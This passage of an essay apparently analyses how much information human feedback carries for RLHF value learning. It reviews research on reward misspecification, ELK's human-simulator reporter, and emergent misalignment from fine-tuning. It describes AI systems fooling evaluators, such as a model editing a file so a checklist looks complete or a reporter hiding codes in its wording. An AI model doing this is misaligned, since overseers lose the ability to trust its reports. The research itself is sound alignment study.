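Lucius Bushnaq, in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, gives the example of a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, which correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal is a particular mixture of attributes. Some of the model's circuits look up facts about elephants and others respond to furriness in any animal, so the model uses both "elephant" and "furry" as concepts. But a dictionary that lists all the animals and all the attributes can't rebuild the activations correctly, because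 it would count an elephant twice, once as an elephant and again as a set of attributes.

Picking "elephant" from a list of the 1,000 animals takes 10 bits. Specifying the same concept in the same model as a weighted combination of attributes takes 50 weights at 4 bits each, or 200 bits, which is 20 times as many.

Several people replied that the attributes are the real units and that "elephant" is only a name for their sum. One of them, Adam Newgas, imagined fine-tuning the model on how many points each animal is worth in Scrabble. New circuits would detect something grey, big, mammalian and high-scoring, while the old circuit for the fact that elephants fear mice would still respond to something grey, big and mammalian. It would then be hard to tell with an interpretability tool what "elephant" meant in the model. Bushnaq called this a good example of something to watch for, but thought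 his point would still hold if part of each animal's representation was unrelated to its attributes.

The value concept could be like the elephant, in that a model might have directions for honesty, suffering and fairness but no circuit that uses their sum. A dictionary might then list only the parts, and the number of bits needed to pick out the concept would rise from 25 to a few hundred. That is still small, but feedback would then have to determine how much each part matters, as it would under Wentworth's narrower claim about the inputs to human values.

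### Pointing to goodness without explaining it

Commenters on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* disagreed about what such small numbers measure. One cited work on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on flawed code. This work often finds that one or a few directions in the model's activations control the behaviour. The commenter took this as a sign that the model's understanding of morality depends on a very small part of the activation space, and so that human values have few dimensions.

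Another commenter replied that the direction only shows how the model rates something on a scale of goodness it already has. Models probably have only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but a single 16-bit number would not explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them, because the number is meaningful only to a network that already has the concept.

The reply distinguishes a pointer, which selects a concept the model already has, from the content of that concept. The 25 bits are the size of a pointer. The commenter who had cited the experiments accepted the distinction and tried to put an upper limit on the size of the content. On this account, a model's knowledge of goodness lies in the parameters that connect the goodness direction to everything else the model represents. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion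 bits, so some decent approximation of goodness fits within that size, alongside the rest of the model's knowledge. The commenter thought it would be interesting to measure what fraction of a model's parameters deal with a given subject.

Suppose the fraction for goodness were one in a thousand. Its content would then be 64 million bits, and at 0.36 bits per comparison, people would need to make about 178 million comparisons to supply it. The largest collection of human comparisons in the budgets above carries well under a million bits. Feedback on that scale might pick out a concept of goodness, but it could not teach a model the concept from scratch, and it could correct only small errors in what the model learned from text.

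One commenter rejected the post's argument from evolution on the grounds that a simple reward signal does not make the resulting values simple. The brain also learns from a lifetime of complicated experience, just as an AI with a simple training objective can learn complicated things from its data. The commenter did not think human values were particularly simple, only small enough to leave the brain room for other things.

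So values could have few dimensions and still contain a lot of information. People might differ mainly in how much weight they give to ten considerations, each of which takes millions of bits to explain. A learner that already understands the ten only has to find ten weights to learn one person's values. An alien would also have to learn the considerations themselves, which would take far more information than the weights. One commenter in the thread accepted that the description of each dimension could be long, "but not arbitrarily high".

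### Whether preferences vary along few directions

If researchers knew that the value concept lay within a small set of dimensions, feedback would need to supply fewer bits to pick it out. A direction within ten known dimensions takes 160 bits, at 16 bits per dimension, instead of 65,536. Researchers look for such dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of data varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The method uses no labels, so any preference it finds already accounted for much of the variation in the data.

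Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, tested an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of 1,536 numbers. They used pairs of short scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts your gums. People had judged which scenario in each pair was more pleasant. The researchers gave the model each pair in both orders, took the difference between the two lists, and found the first principal component of those differences. This single direction identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time. An older model, BERT-large, was right 74.6% of the time after training on the whole labelled training set.

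The labels were needed only to determine whether higher scores along the direction meant more pleasant or less. That takes 1 bit, while storing an arbitrary direction in the same space would take nearly 25,000. But people had already supplied information in other ways. The dataset contained thousands of pairs that someone had written to differ in pleasantness, which helped make pleasantness a main source of variation. Freire and colleagues count the choice of dataset, the pairing and the wording of the prompt as forms of supervision. They also reported the best result from seven prompts and fourteen models, a choice that could supply up to 6.6 bits.

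A direction that is right 73.7% of the time supplies about 0.17 bits per comparison, so it leaves much of people's judgement unexplained. Adding components helped up to somewhere between 10 and 50, and using 100 or more brought no further gain. This suggests that the model represents pleasantness in a few dozen dimensions at most. But the labels recorded pleasantness to a typical American, which is only part of what people value.

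The bottleneck post cites two studies that are closer to RLHF. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* breaks human preferences down into 2,048 orthogonal directions. Among the first 100, most of those that predicted preferences well came before number 40. Choosing one of 40 takes 5.3 bits, and choosing one of 2,048 takes 11. The system can also adapt to a user without retraining by using the existing directions. These results support the idea that a few dozen directions capture most of human preferences, though not the post's guess of about ten.

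The other study, *Alignment is Localized*, looked inside a model for the effect of preference training. Four directions, with about 15% of the total variance, reproduced nearly the whole effect. The other 85% contributed little, so whatever varies most in a model doesn't necessarily matter most. The four directions came from a model that had already been trained. Describing four arbitrary directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would take about 262,000 bits at full precision. The study shows that the result of training was compact, but finding such a result can still take a lot of feedback.

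The data may also make preferences look simpler than they are. If the answers rarely differ in some respect, as Zhang and colleagues found with traditional values, preferences about it are unlikely to show up as a component, even if they are strong.

### Comparing what selection needs with what raters supply

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a count of candidates into a minimum amount of feedback. Suppose M candidates are equally likely, and a learner sees the feedback and names its best guess. At most 1 bit of uncertainty remains about whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P, at most log₂ M bits remain about which candidate is correct. The remaining uncertainty is therefore no more than 1 + P log₂ M. It was log₂ M to begin with, so the feedback must have supplied at least

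(1 − P) log₂ M − 1 bits.

For 34 million candidates and a 5% chance of error, this comes to 0.95 × 25 − 1, or about 22.8 bits. Raters with InstructGPT's level of agreement supply at most 0.36 bits per comparison, so the learner needs at least about 63 comparisons.

| What feedback has to pick out | Bits | Minimum comparisons for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| One of 34 million features | 25 | 63 |
| A direction within ten known dimensions | 160 | 420 |
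| Ten features | 228 | 600 |
| Ten features with weights | 268 | 710 |
| A hundred features with weights | 2,400 | 6,300 |
| Any direction, to within 26 degrees | 4,900 | 13,000 |
| Any direction, to within 1.8 degrees | 20,000 | 54,000 |
| Any direction, at 16 bits per entry | 65,536 | 173,000 |

These comparisons are ideal in that each one divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible and the raters' mistakes are independent. Fano's inequality gives only a minimum, so 63 comparisons might not be enough.

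To estimate how many comparisons would be enough, suppose we pick the feature that best matches the raters' choices. Assume that each wrong feature disagrees with the right one on a random half of the comparisons, and that raters are right 84% of the time. After m comparisons, the chance that a particular wrong feature matches the raters' choices at least as well as the right one is at most 0.867^m. For 142 comparisons, that limit is about 1.5 in a billion. Multiplying it by 34 million wrong features gives at most about a 5% chance that any of them does as well as the right one. Under these assumptions, the number of comparisons needed is somewhere between 63 and 142.

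Existing datasets are far larger. HH-RLHF carries an estimated 61,000 bits, enough for every row of the table except the last, which it narrowly misses. Even if some of those bits are about formatting, plenty would remain to pick out a hundred weighted features. If the candidates start out about equally likely, a shortage of bits is therefore unlikely to stop feedback from selecting the value concept. However, an unfavourable prior could add more to the number of bits needed than any row of the table, and a rival that agrees with the value concept on every comparison breaks the assumption that wrong candidates disagree with it half the time.

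Serving people with different values takes more bits, but still not many. If ten communities each had a different target among the 34 million features, a model would need 250 bits to find all ten. That is only ten times as many as for one community, even though the number of possible combinations is astronomically larger.

### Whether more labels can lower the error

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) uses Fano's inequality to conclude that collecting more labels cannot bring a model's error below a certain floor. If that applied to RLHF, the table would be misleading, because the table assumes that enough comparisons can pick out any candidate.

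Cao describes feedback as a chain with two steps. A person's real wishes shape an internal judgement, and the person then expresses that judgement as a label. Each step can lose information, and the later step can't restore what the earlier one lost. A label therefore carries no more than the narrower step lets through. Let C be that limit in bits. Cao then considers M equally likely targets, each with its own best action, and supposes that acting on the wrong target costs at least L. Whatever the learner does, its average loss is at least

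L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M),

or zero if that number is negative. With 34 million targets and C = 0.36, the floor is 95% of L. If a label could carry 12 bits, the floor would be 48% of L, and it would reach zero at about 24 bits, one short of log₂ M.

A learner can have a high chance of choosing the wrong target and still have a small loss, because L can be very small. In one of Cao's examples, a learner has to put items in order, and its loss is the share of pairs it puts the wrong way round. Two orderings of ten items may differ in only one of the 45 pairs, in which case the floor is at most about 2.2%.

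The formula does not include the number of labels because the theorem gives the learner only one label about the target. Cao concludes from this absence that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". Cao's later analysis of whole datasets also draws a new target for each label, as if a thousand people each answered one yes/no question about their own favourite dish. Questioning another thousand people would not reveal what the first person likes.

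RLHF usually pools its comparisons to learn a single target. If m labels concern the same target, together they can carry up to m × C bits, and the floor becomes

L × (1 − (mC + 1) / log₂ M).

With C = 0.36, the floor falls from 95% of L for one label to 53% for 30, and it reaches zero at 67. A floor of zero doesn't prove that the error disappears, but in the scheme above, 142 pooled comparisons cut the chance of choosing the wrong feature to about 5%, and more comparisons would lower it further. Cao's claim that more labels can't help therefore doesn't hold for pooled labels. It fits better where every user has different values and gives only one or two ratings.

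Cao also derives an upper limit on the error, using a type of result called a PAC-Bayes bound. It limits how much worse a learner does on new feedback than on the m labels it trained on. For losses between 0 and 1, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√((KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

KL measures how far training has moved the learner from its prior. If the learner settles on one candidate c, KL is −ln P(c), which is −log₂ P(c) expressed in nats rather than bits. For one of 34 million equally likely features, KL is 17.3. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 10 percentage points after 1,000 labels and 3 points after 10,000. If the feature's prior were 2^−1000 instead, the limit after 10,000 labels would be 19 points. More labels can therefore make up for a worse prior, as long as the feedback favours the right candidate.

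Cao links the two results by showing that KL also has an upper bound, which grows by at least C with each label. If KL grew that fast, the limit that depends on KL would never drop below 35 percentage points for C = 0.36, however many labels people supplied. But KL can stay below its upper bound, because a learner that only has to choose one entry from a list need not move that far from its prior.

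The PAC-Bayes bound applies to loss measured from the feedback. Cao points out that it does not limit the loss on what people actually want unless the two losses are related.

Part of Cao's argument also holds under pooling. The limit of m × C bits assumes that people judge afresh and make new mistakes each time. If all the labels come from one internal judgement, they carry no more information about what the person wants than that judgement contains. A rater who can't tell sound medical advice from a fluent mistake won't reveal the difference by comparing a thousand more answers. Adding other raters helps only if they make different mistakes.

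## Whether feedback can tell values apart from what raters approve of

Raters could pick one feature out of 34 million in as few as 63 comparisons, but only if every wrong feature differs from the right one on about half of them. A close alternative differs on far fewer, so the total number of bits in a dataset matters less than the number that distinguish the value concept from its closest alternative.

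### Counting the comparisons that separate two concepts

Suppose the value concept and a rival disagree on 1 comparison in 1,000, and raters are right 84% of the time, as InstructGPT's seem to have been. When the concepts disagree, a right answer from the rater multiplies the odds in favour of the value concept by 0.84/0.16 = 5.25, which is 2.39 bits of evidence. A wrong answer divides the odds by the same amount. The average is

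0.84 × 2.39 − 0.16 × 2.39 ≈ 1.6 bits.

Twenty bits of evidence would shift the odds from a thousand to one for the rival to a thousand to one for the value concept. That takes about 12 comparisons on which the two concepts disagree. They disagree on only about one in a thousand randomly chosen comparisons, and the rest don't help separate them, so raters would have to judge about 12,000.

The average of 1.6 bits measures how far an answer shifts the odds between the two concepts, which can keep shifting after the learner is nearly certain. It can therefore exceed 1 bit, the most uncertainty that one comparison can remove. If a learner thinks the two concepts equally likely, one such answer removes about 0.37 bits of uncertainty on average.

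The calculation assumes that raters are as accurate on the disagreements as on other comparisons. Their overall accuracy can't confirm this. If they were right on only 16% of the disagreements, overall accuracy would fall from 84% to 83.9%, a drop too small to notice. The next table shows what happens in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, with 169,352 comparisons and about 169 disagreements, if the learner assumes 84% accuracy on all comparisons.

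| How often raters side with the value concept in a disagreement | Average bits per disagreement | Total bits for the value concept |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | +1.63 | +275 |
| 60% | +0.48 | +81 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.48 | −81 |
| 16% | −1.63 | −275 |

If raters are systematically wrong on these cases, every further label favours the rival on average.

The rival concept "what raters approve of" differs from the value concept only where raters usually get the answer wrong, so more labels from the same raters can't eliminate it. More labels can eliminate a rival such as "the longer answer", because raters sometimes notice that the longer answer is worse.

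### When disagreements are rare and raters barely lean

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, works out how much data it takes to tell two reward functions apart when they differ only on a fraction α of cases. On these hard cases raters lean one way, choosing one answer with probability ½ + ε. On the rest, their choices are coin tosses. If acting on the wrong reward function costs γ on average, then after n comparisons a learner's expected loss, under whichever reward function is worse for it, is at least

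(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), with κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε),

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The quantity κ is the average evidence from one hard case, measured in nats. For raters who are right 84% of the time, ε is 0.34 and κ is 1.13 nats, or 1.63 bits, as in the worked example. When ε is small, κ is about 8ε², so halving the lean quadruples the number of hard cases needed. The data needed therefore grows as 1/(αε²).

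Gaikwad also shows that a learner can achieve this rate if something flags the hard cases. The learner asks raters about only those cases and takes the majority answer. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is hard and the learner wants to cut its expected loss to a thousandth of γ. If raters are right 84% of the time, it needs about 30 hard cases, which it will find among about 30,000 cases. If they are right 55% of the time, it needs about 1,400 hard cases from about 1.4 million. The flag saves people from labelling the other cases, but it doesn't make hard cases more common.

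These results depend on an assumption that Gaikwad's own definition contradicts. In that definition, raters lean towards the better answer under one reward function and towards the worse answer under the other. But the better answer also switches, so raters give the same labels either way, and no amount of data is enough to tell the two reward functions apart. The proofs assume that the labels differ, as they would if raters leaned towards the better answer under both. The 1/(αε²) rule therefore applies to raters who are unreliable but right more often than not, rather than to the raters in the definition, who can be systematically misled. The analysis also assumes that cases arrive independently and that α and ε stay fixed. The working paper describes planned experiments but reports no experimental results.

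A disagreement may not matter much while it stays rare. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so γ can't exceed α, and choosing the wrong concept reduces the reward by at most 0.001 per case on average when 1 case in 1,000 is hard. But optimisation can make hard cases more common. Gaikwad represents this by weighting each case by e^(λs), where s is its score under the learned reward and λ is the strength of the optimisation. If hard cases score one point higher than the rest and λ is 5, their share rises from 0.1% to 13%. Something similar could happen when a system searches many plans for the one raters would like best.

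### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a system of this kind, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera kept showing it. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict the video. So the developers train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and hope it will also be honest about cases people can't follow.

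Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human concepts and reports the result. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. If a thief takes the diamond but makes the video look as if it is still there, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

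If people label every training case correctly, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, and the labels carry no information that distinguishes them. If people make predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes. The developers could then end up with a system that looks for ways to fool the camera, since the human simulator gives a good report when the camera is fooled.

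A model that learns what raters approve of, instead of what is good, is like a human simulator, which reports what a human would believe instead of what is true. The same problem arises in the vault example, where the question is whether a diamond is in a room. That is a plain fact, so the problem doesn't depend on values being vague.

This does not show that training will usually produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case where it might fail. They think it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer questions, since the predictor already represents what is going on, but whether that is true depends on the prior.

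### Differences that raters do not notice

Raters who split evenly between two outputs may think them equally good, or they may have missed an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates pairs that are hard because they are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a rater's choice are

η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is how much better one output is on careful reflection, β is how much attention the rater gives to what makes it better, and η covers the rater's habits, such as favouring the first answer. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where β = 1 and η = 0.

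Suppose an attentive rater would choose the better output 90% of the time, which makes the true difference Δ about 2.2. If β is 0.1, raters choose the better output 55% of the time, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to their choices gives a difference of 0.22. The number of labels needed to tell which output is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), and no number is enough if β is 0. To be right 95% of the time in this example, a learner needs at least 67 labels if β is 0.1 and at least about 6,700 if β is 0.01.

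Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether a pair is close or hidden. Xing proves that any set of rewards can produce the same choice probabilities if the habits η are free to vary between pairs. This result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three outputs and C the worst. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then rank B first. More labels of the same kind only increase the learner's statistical confidence in the wrong ranking.

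Evidence that this distorts real data is limited. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), each comparing two language models. If each model's quality were a single score, the log-odds would sum to zero around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A), apart from sampling noise. The sums were further from zero than noise could easily explain (p = 0.008), but using single scores lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison after a rough correction for noise. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also cause the discrepancy. The votes can't show how often people missed something important, because nobody knows which answer was really better.

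A rater who misses something may also form a definite false belief. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 example in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In a later experiment, a language model edited a file so that a checklist looked complete, and the simulated evaluator did not notice.

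Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. In their theory, an outcome has features, such as "task completed" and "file tampered with", and its value is a weighted sum of them. The evaluator applies the right weights to the features they believe are present. Suppose completion is worth 1 and tampering −5:

| What happened | What the evaluator believes | Feedback |
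|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Task completed | 1 |
| File tampered with, unnoticed | Task completed | 1 |
| File tampered with, obviously | File tampered with | −5 |

A learner that takes the feedback at face value concludes from the first two rows that tampering is as good as completing the task. A learner that knows what the evaluator believed concludes from them only that completion is worth 1, and still doesn't know the value of tampering. The third row shows that this value is −5, which the learner can then apply to the tampering that the evaluator missed.

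Lang and Forré show that the remaining ambiguity consists, in general, of every change to the weights that alters the value of some outcome without altering any of the feedback. They prove that it disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all their observations can be combined to give the features of every possible outcome. So evaluators don't have to catch every case of tampering, and in this noise-free theory recognising a single case may be enough.

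This would eliminate the rival "what looks good to evaluators", but only for a learner that knows what the evaluators believed each time. A learner that wrongly assumed they had noticed the tampering would take their approval as approval of tampering. Lang and Forré also assume that evaluators can give an exact numerical score to everything they see. They relax the requirement for a precise model of beliefs and suggest building an approximate one from a large pretrained model, but have not tested this.

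### How strongly people prefer one answer

Even if raters could see everything that matters, a comparison would record only which answer they prefer, not how much they prefer it. Comparisons can therefore fail to show which answer is better for people on average, even with only two answers and unlimited raters, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI.

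Suppose answer A is better than B by 1 point for 75% of people and worse by 4 points for the other 25%. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 55% of comparisons even though it is 0.25 points worse on average. A would also win 55% if it were better by 0.21 points for everyone, so the pooled labels look the same in both cases.

Feedback might pick out "what wins most often" instead of the intended value. Halpern and colleagues explain that, given unlimited data and the freedom to assign each answer any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. It favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a smaller group strongly prefers.

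If people split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with strong opposing views. Asking each person a second, related question can help distinguish these cases, because with two camps, a person's first answer helps predict their second. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify a population's mix of preferences. Developers could then decide how to weigh a large loss for a few people against a small gain for many. Ordinary reward-model training can't use the connection between a person's answers, because it treats raters as interchangeable.

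How long people take to answer may also show how strongly they prefer something. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and almost nothing about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, because people took longer when the two bars were almost equally close to the target. But everyone could see the bars, so the experiment doesn't show that response times would reveal a difference that raters had overlooked, and someone fooled by a fluent answer might choose it quickly.

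### Choosing comparisons where rivals differ

In the worked example, a dozen well-chosen comparisons could replace 12,000 random ones. Developers first have to find the hard cases, where the value concept and its rival give different answers. Gaikwad suggests training two reward models on different views of the data and flagging cases where their predictions differ. If this method flags only half of the hard cases, developers have to search twice as many cases.

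Choosing cases where the intended value and a rival concept disagree can rule out the rival if raters judge those cases correctly. A rater who prefers a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one provides evidence against "the longer answer", much as moving the coin ruled out "go right" in the video game. When the rival is "what raters approve of", this method backfires, because the chosen cases are the ones that raters get wrong. Xing makes the related point that when the difference between two answers is hidden, choosing the pair more cleverly does not make raters pay more attention to it.

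The reward model also has to learn from the chosen cases. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that when training adjusts only a reward model's final linear layer, the model can rank two answers the opposite way from every rater, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons. A few separating comparisons might therefore have little effect unless developers give them extra weight or train more of the network.

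### Helping evaluators see more

If raters are wrong because they lack information, developers can try to give them more. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to do this in the vault example:

| Who labels the cases | Rival this removes | Rival that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| The person who planned the tampering | What an observer would believe | The best conclusion anyone could draw from existing human knowledge |
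| A person whom AI assistants have taught new science | The best conclusion from existing human knowledge | The best conclusion people could reach with that help |
| A person who reasons with the best predictive model that training can find | The best conclusion people could reach by doing science | Unclear, because the model might have no concept of a diamond |

Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred weaknesses and someone exploits the ninth. An observer who thinks of only a few others will label the case wrongly, but the person who planned the exploit will label it correctly. If training uses the planner's labels, a reporter that simulates the observer does badly, while one that checks for all hundred weaknesses does well. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

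Each improvement in feedback pushes the remaining disagreements between values and rater approval further beyond what people can understand. The version of rater approval that still fits the feedback is therefore better than the one it replaces, and may be good enough for many uses. It is least trustworthy when an AI makes plans that no human can follow, even with assistance.

### Changing the prior instead of the labels

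When two concepts fit all the feedback, developers can still try to bias training towards one of them. Penalising complexity might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator needs only a way to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones, while the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues argue, however, that translation could become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. They are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse computation that the predictor has already done.

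The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for better ideas, which drew 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. One family uses pairs of cases where the video is the same but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator, unlike a translator, gives the same answer to both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a simulator could earn that reward by choosing at random among the answers that fit the video.

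Another family of proposals rewards a reporter for giving answers that help a second AI, for example to work out the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could succeed by hiding a code in its choice of words. Some proposals block simple codes of this kind, and the Alignment Research Center awarded them prizes because breaking them takes more pessimistic assumptions. Like those in the original report, the counterexamples show possible failures without estimating how often they would happen.

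These methods aim to remove the human simulator, including the versions that better labels would not remove. They add no bits that separate the simulator from the translator. If one worked, it would do so by giving the translator a higher prior.

### Adding written principles

People can often state a rule that they fail to follow when they are rushed or fooled. Raters who favour confident answers might still agree that a correct answer is better than a confident one. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, a language model judges outputs against a list of written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ones. A principle that puts correctness ahead of confidence can count against the rival concept "confident answers" in cases where raters' labels would favour it. This can take little information, because the model already has both concepts.

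A principle rules out only the rival concepts that its writers thought of. Halpern and colleagues point out that people also disagree about which principles to include, and that someone still has to decide what to do when two conflict. "What the people who wrote the principles approve of" therefore remains a rival concept. Gaikwad adds that the lower bound on a learner's loss still applies if the resulting judgements are biased on some share of cases.

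The model also has to interpret the words it is given. If it is asked whether some medical advice is correct, it could answer from what it has learned about medicine or from what it expects a typical reader to believe. The two answers differ when the advice contains a mistake that most readers would miss. Telling the model to prefer correct answers does not determine which one it will give, because a human simulator would interpret "correct" as "what people would consider correct".

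## What fine-tuning experiments show about which concept gets picked

When two concepts fit the same feedback equally well, the learner's prior decides between them. That prior can't be observed directly in a network, but fine-tuning experiments give some idea of it. In these experiments, researchers train a model on examples that fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, then ask it about a subject the examples didn't cover. If the model follows the broad rule, that rule was probably easier to reach in training.

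### How bad code and bad advice spread

The best-known experiments of this kind concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in many other areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics. Afterwards the model denied being aligned with human values and gave malicious answers to many unrelated questions, whereas models trained on secure code did not.

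This happens even without RLHF. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned base models and asked them questions formatted as a chat. When the speakers were "User" and "Assistant", the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, compared with 3% for models trained on secure code. When the speakers were "User_1" and "User_2", the insecure-code models' rate fell to 6%. This suggests that training mostly changed one character the model can play and left much of its other writing unchanged.

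*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain, the team generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and training on the correct answers did not. The rule "give bad advice about cars" would have fitted the car examples, but the model learned something much broader.

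### Why the general solution wins

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to make a model give bad advice only on medical questions. They first trained it on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Adding good advice from other domains did not solve the problem. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With much less than that, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, did work. During training, the researchers penalised any difference between the new model's predictions on non-medical questions and the original model's.

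| Training data | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad medical advice to twelve parts good advice elsewhere | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore represent the narrow solution. But when Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and kept training, the model became generally misaligned again. On the medical examples themselves, the general solution achieved a lower loss than the narrow one with a smaller change to the parameters, and adding random noise to those parameters degraded its performance less.

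A model that gives bad answers to every kind of question also does better on the medical examples than one that follows the narrow rule. People discussing the result online suggested that this is because the narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and any doubt lowers the probability it gives the bad answer. If it is 95% sure, it gives the bad answer about 95% of the probability that an unconditionally bad model would, a loss of 0.074 bits per example, or about 440 bits over 6,000 examples. One participant objected that models recognise medical questions easily, but even at 99.9% confidence the total loss would be about 9 bits.

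If this explanation is right, the experiment measures the combined effect of the prior and the examples, which slightly favour the general rule. This small effect adds up over thousands of examples. The size of the parameter change is closer to a measure of the prior, because training moves in small steps and tends to find nearby solutions first.

A weaker KL penalty produced a more worrying result. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, so it appeared to have learned the narrow rule. But when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made, the general misalignment appeared. The model had learned the broad rule, and the penalty had only kept its effect too weak to show up in a test of the model's answers.

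The explanation is still incomplete. Soligo and colleagues point out that their measures have little theoretical grounding and that they have not used them to predict how a model will generalise. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closer in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmful its answers to those questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning rate over the course of training to look for a better-behaved model that fitted the training data equally well, but did not find one.

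There is also reason for caution about the percentages in these experiments. A language model usually grades the answers, and researchers count an answer as misaligned if its score falls below some threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rates for the same answers shift substantially with a different judge or threshold, and that they can reflect a general loss of ability rather than misalignment.

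### Whether the examples say more than they seem to

Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o write the bad advice, using a short system prompt that asked for "subtle", "narrow" and "plausible" misalignment. One commenter found the result less surprising for this reason, because learning to behave as if that prompt were always present could be easier than learning a rule with a condition attached. The commenter took the result mainly as evidence that it takes very few "bits of personality" to produce such data.

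A two-sentence prompt of about 50 tokens carries 50 to 150 bits, at 1 to 3 bits per token. The 6,000 answers carry far more, but nearly all of that information concerns medicine and wording. The answers can't provide more information about the instruction behind them than the instruction contains. On this view, the model learned a short description of the writer during fine-tuning and then applied it everywhere. That description left out the prompt's requirement that the misalignment be narrow.

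The objection leaves open whether the effect needs text written by a model told to misbehave. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning. They let o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, write its own responses and had a grader reward the inaccurate ones. The model became broadly misaligned even though it received only a score. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. But the grader was a language model following a prompt, so its rewards also reflect a short instruction. The experiment shows that a little information is enough, as the commenter had suggested.

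Results with human-written data are more mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and their co-workers trained models on answers to chemistry questions from the archive of the website Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted answer to each question or the most downvoted one. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, even though nobody had told the people who wrote them to misbehave. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on harmless human-written data, it also became mildly incoherent and misaligned within ten steps.

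A likely reason is that fine-tuning on any unfamiliar text can weaken a model's earlier safety training. If so, only part of the measured misalignment comes from the model picking out a concept of badness. The gap between the figures for upvoted and downvoted answers is better evidence for that part than either figure alone.

### Switching between good and bad

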